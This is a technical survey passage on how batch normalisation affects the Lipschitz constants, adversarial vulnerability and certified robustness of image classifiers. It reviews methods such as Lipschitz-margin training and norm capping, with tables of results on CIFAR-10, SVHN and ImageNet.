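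Networks could be sensitive to unfamiliar directions without normalisation too, so comparing matched networks with and without it gives better evidence. Soleymani and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The networks with batch norm often kept their accuracy under very light noise but lost it sharply once the noise passed a moderate level, while those without it typically declined more gradually.

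### Why normalisation can also shrink the constant

Than starts with networks that have no normalisation and whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most s₁, s₂, and so on. Some of these networks have a Lipschitz constant equal to the product of these limits. For example, networks built from scaled identity matrices reach it because the matrices all stretch the same directions. When the variances are large, batch norm layers have small Lipschitz constants, so the product bound falls exponentially with the number of batch norm layers.

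The lemma behind this result, which leaves out γ, overstates the Lipschitz constant of a batch norm layer. The proof correctly finds that the layer's derivative is a diagonal matrix, but then takes its Frobenius norm (the length of the vector of channel factors) instead of its spectral norm (the largest factor).

Correcting the lemma strengthens the argument. In a layer of 512 channels with equal variances, the vector's largest entry falls below 1 once the standard deviations exceed 1, whereas its length falls below 1 only once they exceed 22.6.

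With γ included, a channel factor is below 1 when the standard deviation exceeds |γ| and above 1 when it is smaller. Than assumes large standard deviations, and the ResNet18 weights in the experiments could grow until most layers had them. Orthogonal weights prevent this growth. If we ignore ε, every channel has a variance of 1 after a batch norm layer with γ = 1. A square orthogonal matrix preserves the sum of the variances, so the channels entering the next batch norm have an average variance of 1. Unless all the variances are equal, at least one is below 1, and the factor for that channel is above 1.

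Smaller weights and ReLUs both make this worse. A ReLU reduces the variance of a standard normal channel from 1 to 0.34. If the next weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and as many outputs as inputs, the average variance of its outputs is also at most 0.34, so the largest factor in the following batch norm is at least 1.7. Twenty such layers would multiply the product bound by at least 47,000. In certified training with 1-Lipschitz weights, as here, batch norm with γ = 1 cannot lower the bound and will nearly always raise it.

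One network can satisfy both theorems. Multiplying every rotation in the two-channel example by 10 raises the standard deviations to about 13.7 and 3.7, so the variances are large, as Than assumes, and the channel factors fall to 0.07 and 0.27. Each batch norm layer now shrinks every signal. But each weight matrix now has a norm of 10, which offsets the smaller factors, so the network computes exactly the same function as before, with the same Lipschitz constant of at least 776. A measurement of batch norm's factors alone, such as Than's 10⁻²⁵, therefore cannot show whether a network is sensitive.

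Than's comparison also concerns two families of networks with the same limits on their weights. Removing batch norm from an architecture and retraining it would not necessarily give a larger Lipschitz constant, because training would find different weights.

### Gradients at initialisation and the smoothness of the loss

The theorem uses unusual, constructed weights, but a related gradient explosion occurs with random ones. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, recount a mean-field analysis from the same year in which Yang and colleagues proved that stacking batch norm layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function. The analysis covers networks with random weights in the limit of very wide layers. Soleymani and colleagues chose a linear network for their own lower bound partly because,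 they say, this growth was slowest with linear activations.

This result applies to untrained networks that normalise with statistics from the current batch. Training changes the weights, and networks whose gradients explode badly enough do not train at all. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths on MNIST and found that those with batch norm could not be trained beyond a certain depth. This limit rose with the batch size and then levelled off, as the analysis had predicted, with a theoretical maximum of roughly 40 layers. Networks used in practice are ones that could be trained, so their sensitivity may be far below what the result at initialisation would suggest.

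A certificate depends on how the scores change with the image, whereas the smoothing effect of batch norm reported by Santurkar and colleagues (2018) concerns how the loss changes as training adjusts the network. Their result therefore only appears to contradict the claim that batch norm increases sensitivity. As Than explains, they showed that a single batch norm layer can lower the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which makes gradients more stable and predictable during optimisation.

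Because of scale invariance, multiplying the weights before a batch norm layer by 10 does not change the network's sensitivity to the image, but it makes the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights 10 times smaller.

The smoothing from one layer also does not extend to every deep network. Soleymani and colleagues kept the network's input fixed and placed their two nearly equal inputs in the first layer's weights. The outputs separate as before, so the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights can also grow exponentially with depth.

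### Attacks with and without batch norm

Galloway and colleagues measured the effect of batch norm on trained networks by training the same architecture with and without it. They chose VGG networks because the design predates the widespread use of batch norm, so removing the layer would change little else. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD within an l2 radius of 0.03√d for an input of d values, or about 1.7 for the small colour images of SVHN and CIFAR-10. This radius is not comparable with the standard 36/255, because they had first scaled each data set to a variance of 1.

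On SVHN, batch norm raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy under the l2 attack from 22.0% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.7%, and accuracy under attack fell from 65.6% to 59.7%. When the attack could instead change each input value by up to 0.03, batch norm lowered accuracy more, from 52.9% to 35.7%. Random noise also hurt the networks with batch norm more, so the effect is not limited to adversarial attacks.

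If sensitivity grew exponentially with depth in such networks, the gap should widen quickly as one adds layers. A second set of VGG networks on CIFAR-10, which Galloway and colleagues trained for longer, shows no such pattern. These are the accuracies when each value could move by up to 0.03:

| Layers | Without batch norm (%) | With batch norm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| 11 | 53.7 | 43.8 |
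| 13 | 40.3 | 28.5 |
| 16 | did not train | 28.9 |
| 19 | did not train | 30.0 |

The gap is 15 points at eight layers and about 12 points at 13 layers. The networks with batch norm did no worse at 19 layers than at 13. They also started training at a higher learning rate, which batch norm is often used to allow, but this did not restore the lost accuracy.

The effect can be large even without depth. In a small fully connected network on MNIST, a single batch norm layer left clean accuracy at about 98% but cut accuracy under attack from 66.7% to 22.9%. When Galloway and colleagues enlarged the images from 28 to 56 pixels on a side, accuracy under attack was 53.2% without batch norm and 8.6% with it. Strong weight decay at this size raised these figures to 87.9% and 66.2%. Weight decay could still help the normalised network because only one of its layers had batch norm. The other layers were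 not scale-invariant, so the penalty still constrained them.

An attack can also fail on a network that isn't robust, because the network's gradients are uninformative. To rule this out on ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues made adversarial images on one VGG network and tried them on others. Networks without batch norm, tested on images made with normalised networks, were 10.5 to 16.4 points more accurate than normalised networks tested on images made without batch norm. But this comparison changes both the source of the images and the target. When the source is the same, the target that matches it in using or not using batch norm is less accurate. Against images made on an 11-layer network with batch norm, a 13-layer network was 58.2% accurate without batch norm and 45.0% with it. Against images made without batch norm, the figures were 37.8% and 42.9%. The transfer test is therefore weaker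 evidence than the direct attacks.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of networks. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, each in an l2 and an l∞ version, on nine combinations of network and data set. Batch norm raised clean accuracy in all nine and lowered attack accuracy in all 36 comparisons. These are some of their results for PGD with an l2 radius of 0.25:

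| Network and data | Clean, without (%) | Clean, with (%) | Attack, without (%) | Attack, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, SVHN | 95.4 | 96.3 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 93.7 | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 66.5 | 70.5 | 30.4 | 16.8 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 71.6 | 76.5 | 28.0 | 19.5 |

Layer norm, instance norm and group norm also lowered accuracy under attack. With layer norm, the ResNet50's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was only 7.2%. Layer norm uses no running statistics, so a mismatch between running and batch statistics cannot be the whole explanation.

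### Features or amplification

Benz and colleagues attribute the effect to which features the networks learn. Non-robust features are patterns in images that predict the label well but reverse under a tiny perturbation. In one experiment, they built a training set in which only such features predicted the label. A ResNet18 without batch norm never exceeded 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, while the same network with batch norm began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another experiment, robust features pointed to one class and non-robust features to a different one. The network with batch norm first followed the robust features and later switched to the non-robust ones, while the network without it followed the robust features throughout.

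This explanation is compatible with one based on channel factors. A feature that varies little in ordinary images can still predict the label, and a network has to amplify it before later layers can use it. Batch norm does this automatically, as in the two-channel example. Benz and colleagues measured how well the direction of the loss gradient at an image agrees with its direction at a slightly perturbed copy. The agreement was lower with batch norm, which means that the function bends more sharply near the image. They did not measure channel factors or Lipschitz constants, so their experiments do not show how much of the vulnerability comes from this amplification.

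### From attack accuracy to certificates

A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack at the same radius. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, certified accuracy can therefore be at most 9.2% with batch norm and 29.2% without it. At least for these networks, part of the difficulty comes from real sensitivity, which a better bound would not remove.

The ceiling doesn't show how close a product bound would come to it. For the standard network that Leino and colleagues tested, the product bound certified none of the images, although the network withstood the attack on almost a third of them. So removing batch norm could raise the ceiling by 20 points and still leave certified accuracy at zero.

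Attack accuracy does not translate directly into a Lipschitz constant either, because it also depends on the margins. A network that falls to more attacks may have a larger constant, smaller margins or both, and neither group reported the margins needed to tell which. Galloway and colleagues suspected that the margins were responsible, arguing that normalising every signal to the same mean and variance discards information that would help the network separate clear examples from ambiguous ones.

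These results may also not carry over to certified training, because all the networks so far had ordinary training, which does not reward robustness. Adversarial training, which feeds the network attacked images, does reward it. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with attacked images only, batch norm had no influence on accuracy under attack. They reason that this training discards non-robust features anyway. A network with batch norm therefore need not have this vulnerability.

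The difference returns when training mixes clean and attacked images. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet with equal weight on both kinds of image. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The network with batch norm reached 59.3% accuracy on clean images and 13.6% under PGD attack, while the one without normalisation reached 74.1% and 23.6%.

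Wang and colleagues blame batch norm's statistics rather than the layer's sensitivity. Clean and attacked images produce clearly different means and variances inside the network, and one set of running statistics fits neither well. Xie and Yuille had earlier given each kind of image its own batch norm layers, but at inference it is not known which kind an image is. Wang and colleagues' comparison does not completely isolate batch norm, because the network without it also standardises its weights, which gives all filters in a layer the same length. They did this to keep training stable, but it would also prevent the short filters that loosen a product bound.

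Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, instead keep the layers. They adversarially train only part of a network and vary how they optimise the batch norm layers, to see how this affects robustness. Such experiments can show whether these layers matter more than others for resisting an attack, but they do not measure Lipschitz bounds.

Training that penalises the product bound needs no attacked images, so it avoids the conflict between two sets of statistics. The penalty acts directly on the spectral norms and, if the bound includes batch norm, on the channel factors.

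## Counting batch norm in the certificate during training

The earliest penalties on spectral norms left batch norm out. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) added the squared spectral norm of every weight matrix, scaled by a fixed coefficient, to the training loss. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) derived Lipschitz bounds for linear layers, convolutions, sums and activations, but not for batch norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that both groups nevertheless used batch norm in their experiments.

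Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, found that, of four methods based on the product bound, only the one by Gouk and colleagues accounted for batch norm. They argued that the other three were missing important terms, because batch norm multiplies each weight matrix by a diagonal scaling matrix. On their own networks, which had batch norm after every convolution, the product bound ranged from 10¹² to 10²³. They abandoned the bound and instead penalised the largest gradient of the loss in each batch. A sample of gradients gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so this penalty doesn't produce a certificate.

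Tsuzuku and colleagues kept the product bound and put batch norm into it. Their method is Lipschitz-margin training, or LMT.

### The training step

LMT adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the target radius and L is the current bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It computes L by multiplying the constants of consecutive layers and adding those of parallel branches, so a residual block whose branch has constant K contributes a factor of 1 + K. L is differentiable with respect to the weights, so the optimiser can lower it directly.

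With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of one image's loss with respect to L is √2 · c · (1 − p), where p is the probability that the altered scores give the correct class. Images short of margin therefore contribute most of the pressure to lower L, because p is near 1 for images with plenty of margin. A fixed penalty such as Yoshida and Miyato's applies the same pressure regardless of margin.

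Training was unstable in this plain form, so Tsuzuku and colleagues raised c gradually over the first five epochs and multiplied the addition by the fraction of the required margin that the image already had, up to 1. For a misclassified image the fraction is zero, which leaves the ordinary loss. For a correctly classified image with too little margin, the addition equals the current margin, so the highest-scoring wrong class ends up with the same score as the correct class. They treated the fraction as a constant when computing gradients.

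### Batch norm in the bound

The simplest way to include batch norm is to multiply the Lipschitz bound by batch norm's largest channel factor. This is valid but loose when some of the layer's filters have small norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter method, which uses power iteration to estimate the spectral norm of the layer and batch norm combined.

Power iteration starts with a random vector z, scales it to length 1 and passes it through the convolution and the batch norm, with all biases left out. The new z is half the gradient of the squared output length with respect to the old z, which equals MᵀMz, where M is the matrix of the two layers combined. Repeating these steps turns z towards the direction that M enlarges most, and the length of the new z approaches ‖M‖². In the earlier example with small weights, the result is 1 instead of the product bound of 100.

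The software never has to write out M, because it only needs to run the layers and differentiate them. One iteration per training step is enough if z carries over to the next step, since the weights change little in between. The extra computation is about the same as for one more image in the batch.

Running the actual layers also corrects an error in how earlier methods treated convolutions. Yoshida and Miyato rearranged the filters into a matrix and took its spectral norm, which can be smaller than the norm of the convolution. For 3×3 filters applied at every position, Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the convolution's norm is at most three times the matrix's.

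Because power iteration approaches the norm from below, Tsuzuku and colleagues add a correction after training. Let R be the length of z after the latest iteration, R′ its length one iteration earlier, n the number of inputs to the layer, and Δ = n(R − R′). Then ‖M‖² exceeds R by at most

(Δ + √(Δ(4R + Δ))) / 2

with a probability of at least 1 − √(2/π), or about 20%. That is far too low for one run, but taking the largest upper bound from 128 random starting vectors reduces the chance of failure to less than 10⁻¹². A singular value decomposition avoids the element of chance.

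### Variances that change during training

Batch norm's variances change from batch to batch during training, but Tsuzuku and colleagues used the inference formula in the bound throughout and found that doing so still lowered the Lipschitz constant effectively. The certificates remain valid because they use the final network.

The mismatch could still misdirect the optimiser if L is differentiated with the running variance held constant. Halving a filter would then appear to halve that channel's row in the joint map, but the row grows back to its old length as the running variance adjusts. If each batch contributes a tenth of the new average, 90% of that adjustment happens in 22 steps. A lasting reduction has to come from another change, such as a smaller γ or a filter along which the data vary more. Even a smaller γ may achieve little if β shrinks with it and another batch norm follows,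 because the later layer scales the weaker signal up again.

### Power iteration that locks onto one channel

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that power iteration can fail when applied to a batch norm layer alone, because the vector z converges to a single channel and stays there however much the parameters change.

For example, if two channels have factors of 2 and 1, each iteration multiplies their entries in z by the squares of those factors, 4 and 1, so the second entry shrinks fourfold relative to the first. After about 75 iterations, it is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and is stored as zero. If training later raises the second factor to 50, that entry stays at zero, so the estimate still reflects only the first channel and the bound used in training is far too low.

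Their remedy is to add a small random perturbation to z at every iteration. If a channel's factor is 1.5 times the previous maximum, its entry in z grows 2.25-fold per iteration relative to the entry of the channel that had that maximum. An entry that starts at 0.001 therefore becomes the larger of the two in about nine iterations. A batch norm layer on its own doesn't really need power iteration, since its largest factor can be read off directly.

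The joint map usually avoids the problem because an ordinary convolution mixes the channels. A depthwise convolution keeps them separate, so the problem could still occur.

### Why the penalty reaches few channels at a time

Using the largest factor gives the correct bound, but the gradient of that bound reaches only one channel in each batch norm layer, because the other channels' factors don't affect the maximum. Suppose ten channels in a layer have factors near 100. Each step lowers only the largest, and then another channel takes its place, so the maximum falls about a tenth as fast as it would if every step lowered all ten. This is an inference from the formula, and Tsuzuku and colleagues did not measure how much it slows training.

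The joint map can spread the signal across more channels. Yoshida and Miyato give the gradient of half a matrix's squared spectral norm as ‖M‖ · uvᵀ, where v is the input direction the matrix enlarges most and u is the corresponding output direction. For the joint map, lowering channel i's factor by 1 per cent therefore lowers the norm by about uᵢ² per cent. These squares add up to 1, so if ten channels contribute equally to u, each receives a tenth of the signal at every step. If the joint map is diagonal, u has a single non-zero entry and the signal again reaches only one channel.

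In a network that Yoshida and Miyato trained with this kind of penalty, the singular values of a typical weight matrix were nearly equal. Weight decay made the singular values smaller but left a few much larger than the rest. The near-equal values fit a penalty that pushes down whichever singular value is largest, but these results don't show how the penalty affects channel factors.

### Results with batch norm

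The main test of LMT with batch norm used the 16-layer residual network, with four times the standard number of channels, on the SVHN house-number dataset. Tsuzuku and colleagues set c to 0.01, used no weight decay and applied the joint map inside the residual blocks. More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. Tsuzuku and colleagues could not certify radii this large when they trained the same network with weight decay, the spectral norm penalty or the Parseval method.

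LMT also improved accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack:

| l2 length of perturbation | Weight decay (%) | LMT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 98.3 | 96.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.4 | 86.9 |
| 0.5 | 21.0 | 55.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 17.7 |

A certified radius of 0.029 covers a change of only about 7 of the 255 steps in one colour value, and is a fifth of the usual test radius of 0.141. The attack results suggest that much of the problem was a loose bound, because attacks with perturbations of length 0.5 failed on more than half of the images. That length is about 17 times the radius that LMT could certify for half of them.

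The bound was much tighter on a small handwritten-digit classifier without batch norm, which had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. LMT raised its median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, and the smallest successful perturbations that an attack found were typically 1.72 times the certified radius. The product bound was 1.42 times the steepest slope found with LMT, compared with 39.9 times with ordinary training.

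Batch norm may explain part of the difference between the two networks, but so may depth, the residual connections and the much smaller gain in robustness that c = 0.01 requires. Tsuzuku and colleagues did not use LMT to train a version of the larger network without batch norm, which would have isolated the layer's effect.

They did obtain larger radii by changing the architecture. They replaced each 1×1 convolution that skipped every other row and column with 2×2 average pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution. By their formula, the pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it halves this part of the bound for the same weights. With c raised to 0.1, the median certified radius was above 0.08, enough to cover a one-step change in each of 400 colour values. Clean accuracy fell to 86%.

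### Does batch norm cancel a penalty on the weights?

Tsuzuku and colleagues credit LMT's better results on SVHN to wider margins and to counting batch norm in its Lipschitz bound. In the other methods, batch norm cancels the penalties on the weights. Their comparison changes both factors at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Later measurements partly support the cancellation. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) reports that batch norm's spectral norm rises as the convolution's is forced down, but the norm of the two combined still falls slightly. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) similarly reports that a penalty that left out batch norm reduced both the norm of each convolution and the norm of the convolution and batch norm combined. That test used an 18-layer residual network trained on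 CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

A spectral penalty on the convolution alone can lower the joint norm of the convolution and batch norm, because batch norm's scale invariance cancels only changes in a filter's length, and the penalty can also change its direction. For two filters of length 1, with γ = 1 and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the joint norm is √2 if the filters are parallel and 1 if they are perpendicular, so turning them apart can lower it by up to 29%. The penalty has no such effect on a large factor that comes from a single filter in a direction where the data hardly vary.

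### Comparison with later certified training

The SVHN radii are hard to compare with later results, most of which are for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. Lee, Lee and Park, in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, trained LMT on that benchmark. They compared it with their own method, box constraint propagation (BCP), which combines the product bound with separate upper and lower limits for each neuron:

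| Network | LMT, clean (%) | LMT, attack (%) | LMT, certified (%) | BCP, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 convolutions, 3 dense layers | 56.5 | 49.8 | 37.2 | 49.6 |
| 6 convolutions, 2 dense layers | 63.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 51.3 |
| Wide residual network | 61.3 | 56.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network trained with LMT predicted the same class for every image, while the one trained with BCP reached 20.1% certified accuracy.

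Batch norm cannot explain LMT's results on the first two networks, which contain only convolutions, dense layers and activations. Leino and colleagues reached 58.4% with the second architecture using only the product bound, so the bound was not the obstacle either. They point to LMT's loss, which raises the score of every wrong class, even those whose boundaries are far from the image, whereas the score of their extra class depends only on the most competitive wrong class.

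Leino and colleagues changed the activation as well as the loss, replacing ReLU with MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. This change improved their results substantially. They call comparisons between figures from different papers approximate because the training details differ.

Leino and colleagues list no networks with batch norm. They note that their method could handle batch norm and residual connections by using the bounds of Gouk and colleagues, but they report no such experiment. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) follows their approach, applying a similar penalty to networks that encode data for transmission. It also leaves batch norm out of the bound, giving constants for linear layers, convolutions and two kinds of activation.

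## Capping the scale of batch norm as a separate layer

A penalty discourages large Lipschitz constants but sets no limit on them. Gouk and colleagues set a limit for each layer and enforced it after every training step. They had found deep networks hard to train with a penalty on the product of the layers' norms, probably because that product can become very large.

### The projection

After each update, their method replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

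π(W, λ) = W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

where λ is the chosen limit. A matrix whose norm is below λ stays as it is, and a larger one shrinks until its norm equals λ. In a network of d such layers without residual connections, the product bound is then at most λᵈ.

For batch norm, ‖W‖ is the largest channel factor, D. The variances come from the data, so the method can lower D only by shrinking γ. If D exceeds λ, the method multiplies every γ in the layer by λ/D, even in channels already within the limit. It leaves the shifts β unchanged, so they become larger relative to the signals.

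One could instead reduce only the factors that exceed λ. This method makes an equally large change in the spectral norm but a smaller one in ordinary Euclidean distance. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee for this kind of training requires this method, but they saw no harm from using the other.

They compute D from the running variance, which a certificate needs anyway, because the variance of a single minibatch is noisy. The noise matters more here than in an average, since D depends on the smallest of many estimates. Take a fully connected layer with 512 channels that all have a true standard deviation of 1, and estimate each from 128 normally distributed values. The smallest estimate will typically be about 19% too low, which makes D about 23% too high. A layer exactly at its limit would then lose 19% of its γ unnecessarily, and the projection would not restore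 it.

### What a cap of 1 does to normalisation

If λ = 1 and we ignore ε, |γᵢ| cannot exceed the channel's standard deviation σᵢ before the layer. After the layer, the channel's standard deviation is |γᵢ|, so the layer cannot increase it.

With γ = 1, ordinary batch norm multiplies a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 by 10, which raises its standard deviation to 1. If this is the weakest channel in the layer, a cap of 1 reduces the factor from 10 to 1, so the standard deviation stays at 0.1. A channel with a standard deviation of 5 could still be scaled down to 1.

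If the layer also has a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01, the projection weakens the first channel too:

| Treatment | Spread of the 0.1 channel afterwards | Spread of the 0.01 channel afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 |
| Projection of the whole layer to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit of 1 on each channel separately | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The projection keeps the two channels equal by lowering both to the level of the weaker one. Training can then raise the first channel's γ from 0.01 to 0.1, where its factor reaches the limit of 1. Both channels then have a factor of 1, so the layer no longer evens out their spreads.

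The loss of signal can build up over many layers. Suppose that the weight matrices are square with norms of at most 1, that β is zero, and that a ReLU follows each batch norm layer. If the signals are roughly normal, each ReLU multiplies their variance by 0.34. If their typical standard deviation is 0.1 after the first batch norm layer, it is at most about 0.012 after the fifth and 0.0008 after the tenth. Uncapped layers with γ = 1 would restore it to 1 each time. Positive values of β could keep the ReLUs from cutting the signals, but they would also make the network closer to linear.

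After their attempts with a Lipschitz constant of 1 failed, Srinivas and colleagues concluded that training needs the scale that batch norm introduces. Their layer had no learned γ, so it could not scale its strong channels back up after the weakest one had shrunk them.

Limits of 1 can also prevent a good fit on a much simpler problem. Gouk and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a sine curve with a small, fast ripple added. With λ = 1 in every layer, the networks failed to fit even the sine, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. They attributed this to how the optimiser moves through the permitted weights.

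A higher limit lets a weak channel recover in stages. With λ = 4, two layers can raise a standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 1. The network's sensitivity can also build up layer by layer. In the earlier two-channel example, no channel factor was above 2.73, so a cap of 3 would not have changed the network. Its ten layers still amplified some change in the input at least 776-fold.

A cap on batch norm alone also applies in the same way whether the layer's scale is large because of small weights or because of flat data. In example (a), projecting batch norm to 1 shrinks both inputs a hundredfold, as described earlier. A filter with a larger norm would allow a larger γ, but because of scale invariance, minimizing the training loss does little to increase that norm. In a later comparison, separate capping gave much lower accuracy than a method that clips the convolution and batch norm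 together.

### Accuracy with and without batch norm

Gouk and colleagues wanted their networks to classify new images better, and they measured ordinary test accuracy rather than certified accuracy. In the 2018 version of their paper, they trained several networks with and without batch norm. These are the results with limits on the l2 norm:

| Data and network | Neither (%) | Cap only (%) | Batch norm only (%) | Both (%) |
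|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| SVHN, smaller VGG | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The cap helped more when the network had batch norm. On CIFAR-100, it added 1.4 points without batch norm and 6.0 points with it. So the two can work well together, at least when the cap is loose enough.

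Gouk and colleagues reported smaller gains in the 2021 journal version of the paper. They used batch norm in every network, averaged results over five training runs and tuned separate limits for convolutions, fully connected layers and batch norm. The l2 cap raised VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.5% to 68.3%, and a wide residual network's from 77.9% to 79.0%. On SVHN, where the earlier gain had been about one point, the VGG network's accuracy rose from 96.90% to 96.94%.

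The cap helped most when training images were scarce. On a set of ImageNet photographs split into parts with 9,000 training images each, a wide residual network improved from 68.3% to 75.9%. The l2 version of the cap added about 30% to VGG19's training time.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from limiting γ, because neither version of the paper tests that limit alone. A cap on the convolution's weights could also help by keeping the effective learning rate from falling as the weights grow.

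### Choosing the limit

For VGG19 without batch norm on CIFAR-10, Gouk and colleagues chose λ = 4 for the l2 norm. At λ = 2 the network underfitted. They estimated each spectral norm with a single step of power iteration, so some layers ended up slightly above 4. The limit on batch norm does not have this estimation error.

If nineteen layers each have a limit of 4, their product bound can reach 4¹⁹, or about 270 billion, before counting any batch norm. With that bound, certifying an image at the usual radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 55 billion.

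Only the ratio of margin to bound matters, so the size of λ is not itself the obstacle. But a cap alone does not train the network to improve that ratio.

Finding a good limit also took some care. In the journal version, Gouk and colleagues multiplied all three tuned limits for a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 by a common factor. Limits slightly too low caused a massive loss of accuracy, while higher ones led to a slow decline towards the accuracy of the network without a cap. The best settings differed so much between datasets, networks and norms that Gouk and colleagues could not recommend a typical range.

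### Reuse in uncertainty estimation

The capped layer has been used in networks that estimate their own uncertainty. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) placed a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can become less certain as an input moves away from the training data, but this doesn't work if the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one. The researchers used residual connections to keep different inputs apart and limited the layers' norms so that small input changes would not cause large shifts in the features.

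An earlier method, SNGP, limited only the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added the cap on batch norm after measuring the factor by which it scaled each channel in 15 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 without any limits. The factors reached about 12, and 95% were above 1, so a cap of 1 would have affected nearly every channel.

The cap was set at about 3, the lowest value that kept accuracy good. Noise in the running variance could make training unstable, so the variance was averaged over more batches, with each new batch contributing 1%. This average takes about 230 steps to make 90% of an adjustment, so the cap responds slowly when the signals change.

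Their network reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.2% for a standard wide residual network. It scored 0.958 at separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers by their uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.932 for the standard network and 0.940 for SNGP. These comparisons also change the output layer, so they do not isolate the effect of the cap on batch norm. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) extends this use of Lipschitz-limited networks to Gaussian processes with several outputs.

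### A learned limit for each layer

After capping the Lipschitz constant of batch norm at 1 had failed, Srinivas and colleagues let each batch norm layer learn its own cap. They added the logarithms of these caps to the training loss, since a penalty on their product would have grown exponentially with depth. The convolutions had a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant could grow mainly through batch norm.

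Their formula applies the cap by rescaling the whole layer. They describe this as equivalent to setting a minimum for the running standard deviation, but a minimum would change only the channels whose standard deviation is below it.

The method made little difference to robustness by itself. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 77.4% with standard training and 77.2% with the learned limits. Under a PGD attack of l2 norm 0.1, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 39.7%. A direct penalty on the gradient of the loss raised it to 61.1%, and combining the two gave 63.4%. The networks with learned limits also had a smoother activation function, which may account for some of the two-point gain.

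### The missing certificates

No one appears to have published a certified accuracy for a network with separately capped batch norm. Gouk and colleagues measured test accuracy, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured uncertainty, and Srinivas and colleagues used attacks. Gouk later worked on certificates with Timothy Hospedales. The abstract of their 2020 paper, *Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness*, listed on the research portal CPS-VO, describes Lipschitz-based guarantees for any lp norm and a way to design networks that are easier to certify.

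The limits that worked in practice were far too loose for a certificate based on the product bound. The wide residual network of van Amersfoort and colleagues has 12 residual blocks, each with two convolutions and two batch norm layers in its branch. If all four layers have a limit of 3, the branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 81 and the block a constant of 82, so the bound for all 12 blocks can reach nearly 10²³. Even with every limit at 1, each block could double a perturbation, so the bound would be 4,096, and certifying an image at radius 36/255 would require a margin of more than 800.

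## Clipping the convolution and batch norm together

A cap on batch norm alone restricts a large channel factor even when small convolution weights cancel it, whereas a limit on the norm of the joint map restricts only their combined effect. In example (a), the joint map is the identity, so a joint limit of 1 changes nothing.

If we ignore ε, a separate limit of 1 requires |γᵢ| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖ · sᵢ in every channel, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the filter's length and sᵢ is the spread of the data along it. A joint limit of 1 requires |γᵢ| ≤ sᵢ, because every row of the joint map must have length at most 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since two parallel rows of length 1 have a joint norm of √2. For a filter of length 0.1 and data with a spread of 1, the separate limit caps γ at 0.1, while the joint limit can allow a γ of 1. If the convolution's norm is also at most 1, any layer that satisfies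 the separate limit also satisfies the joint one.

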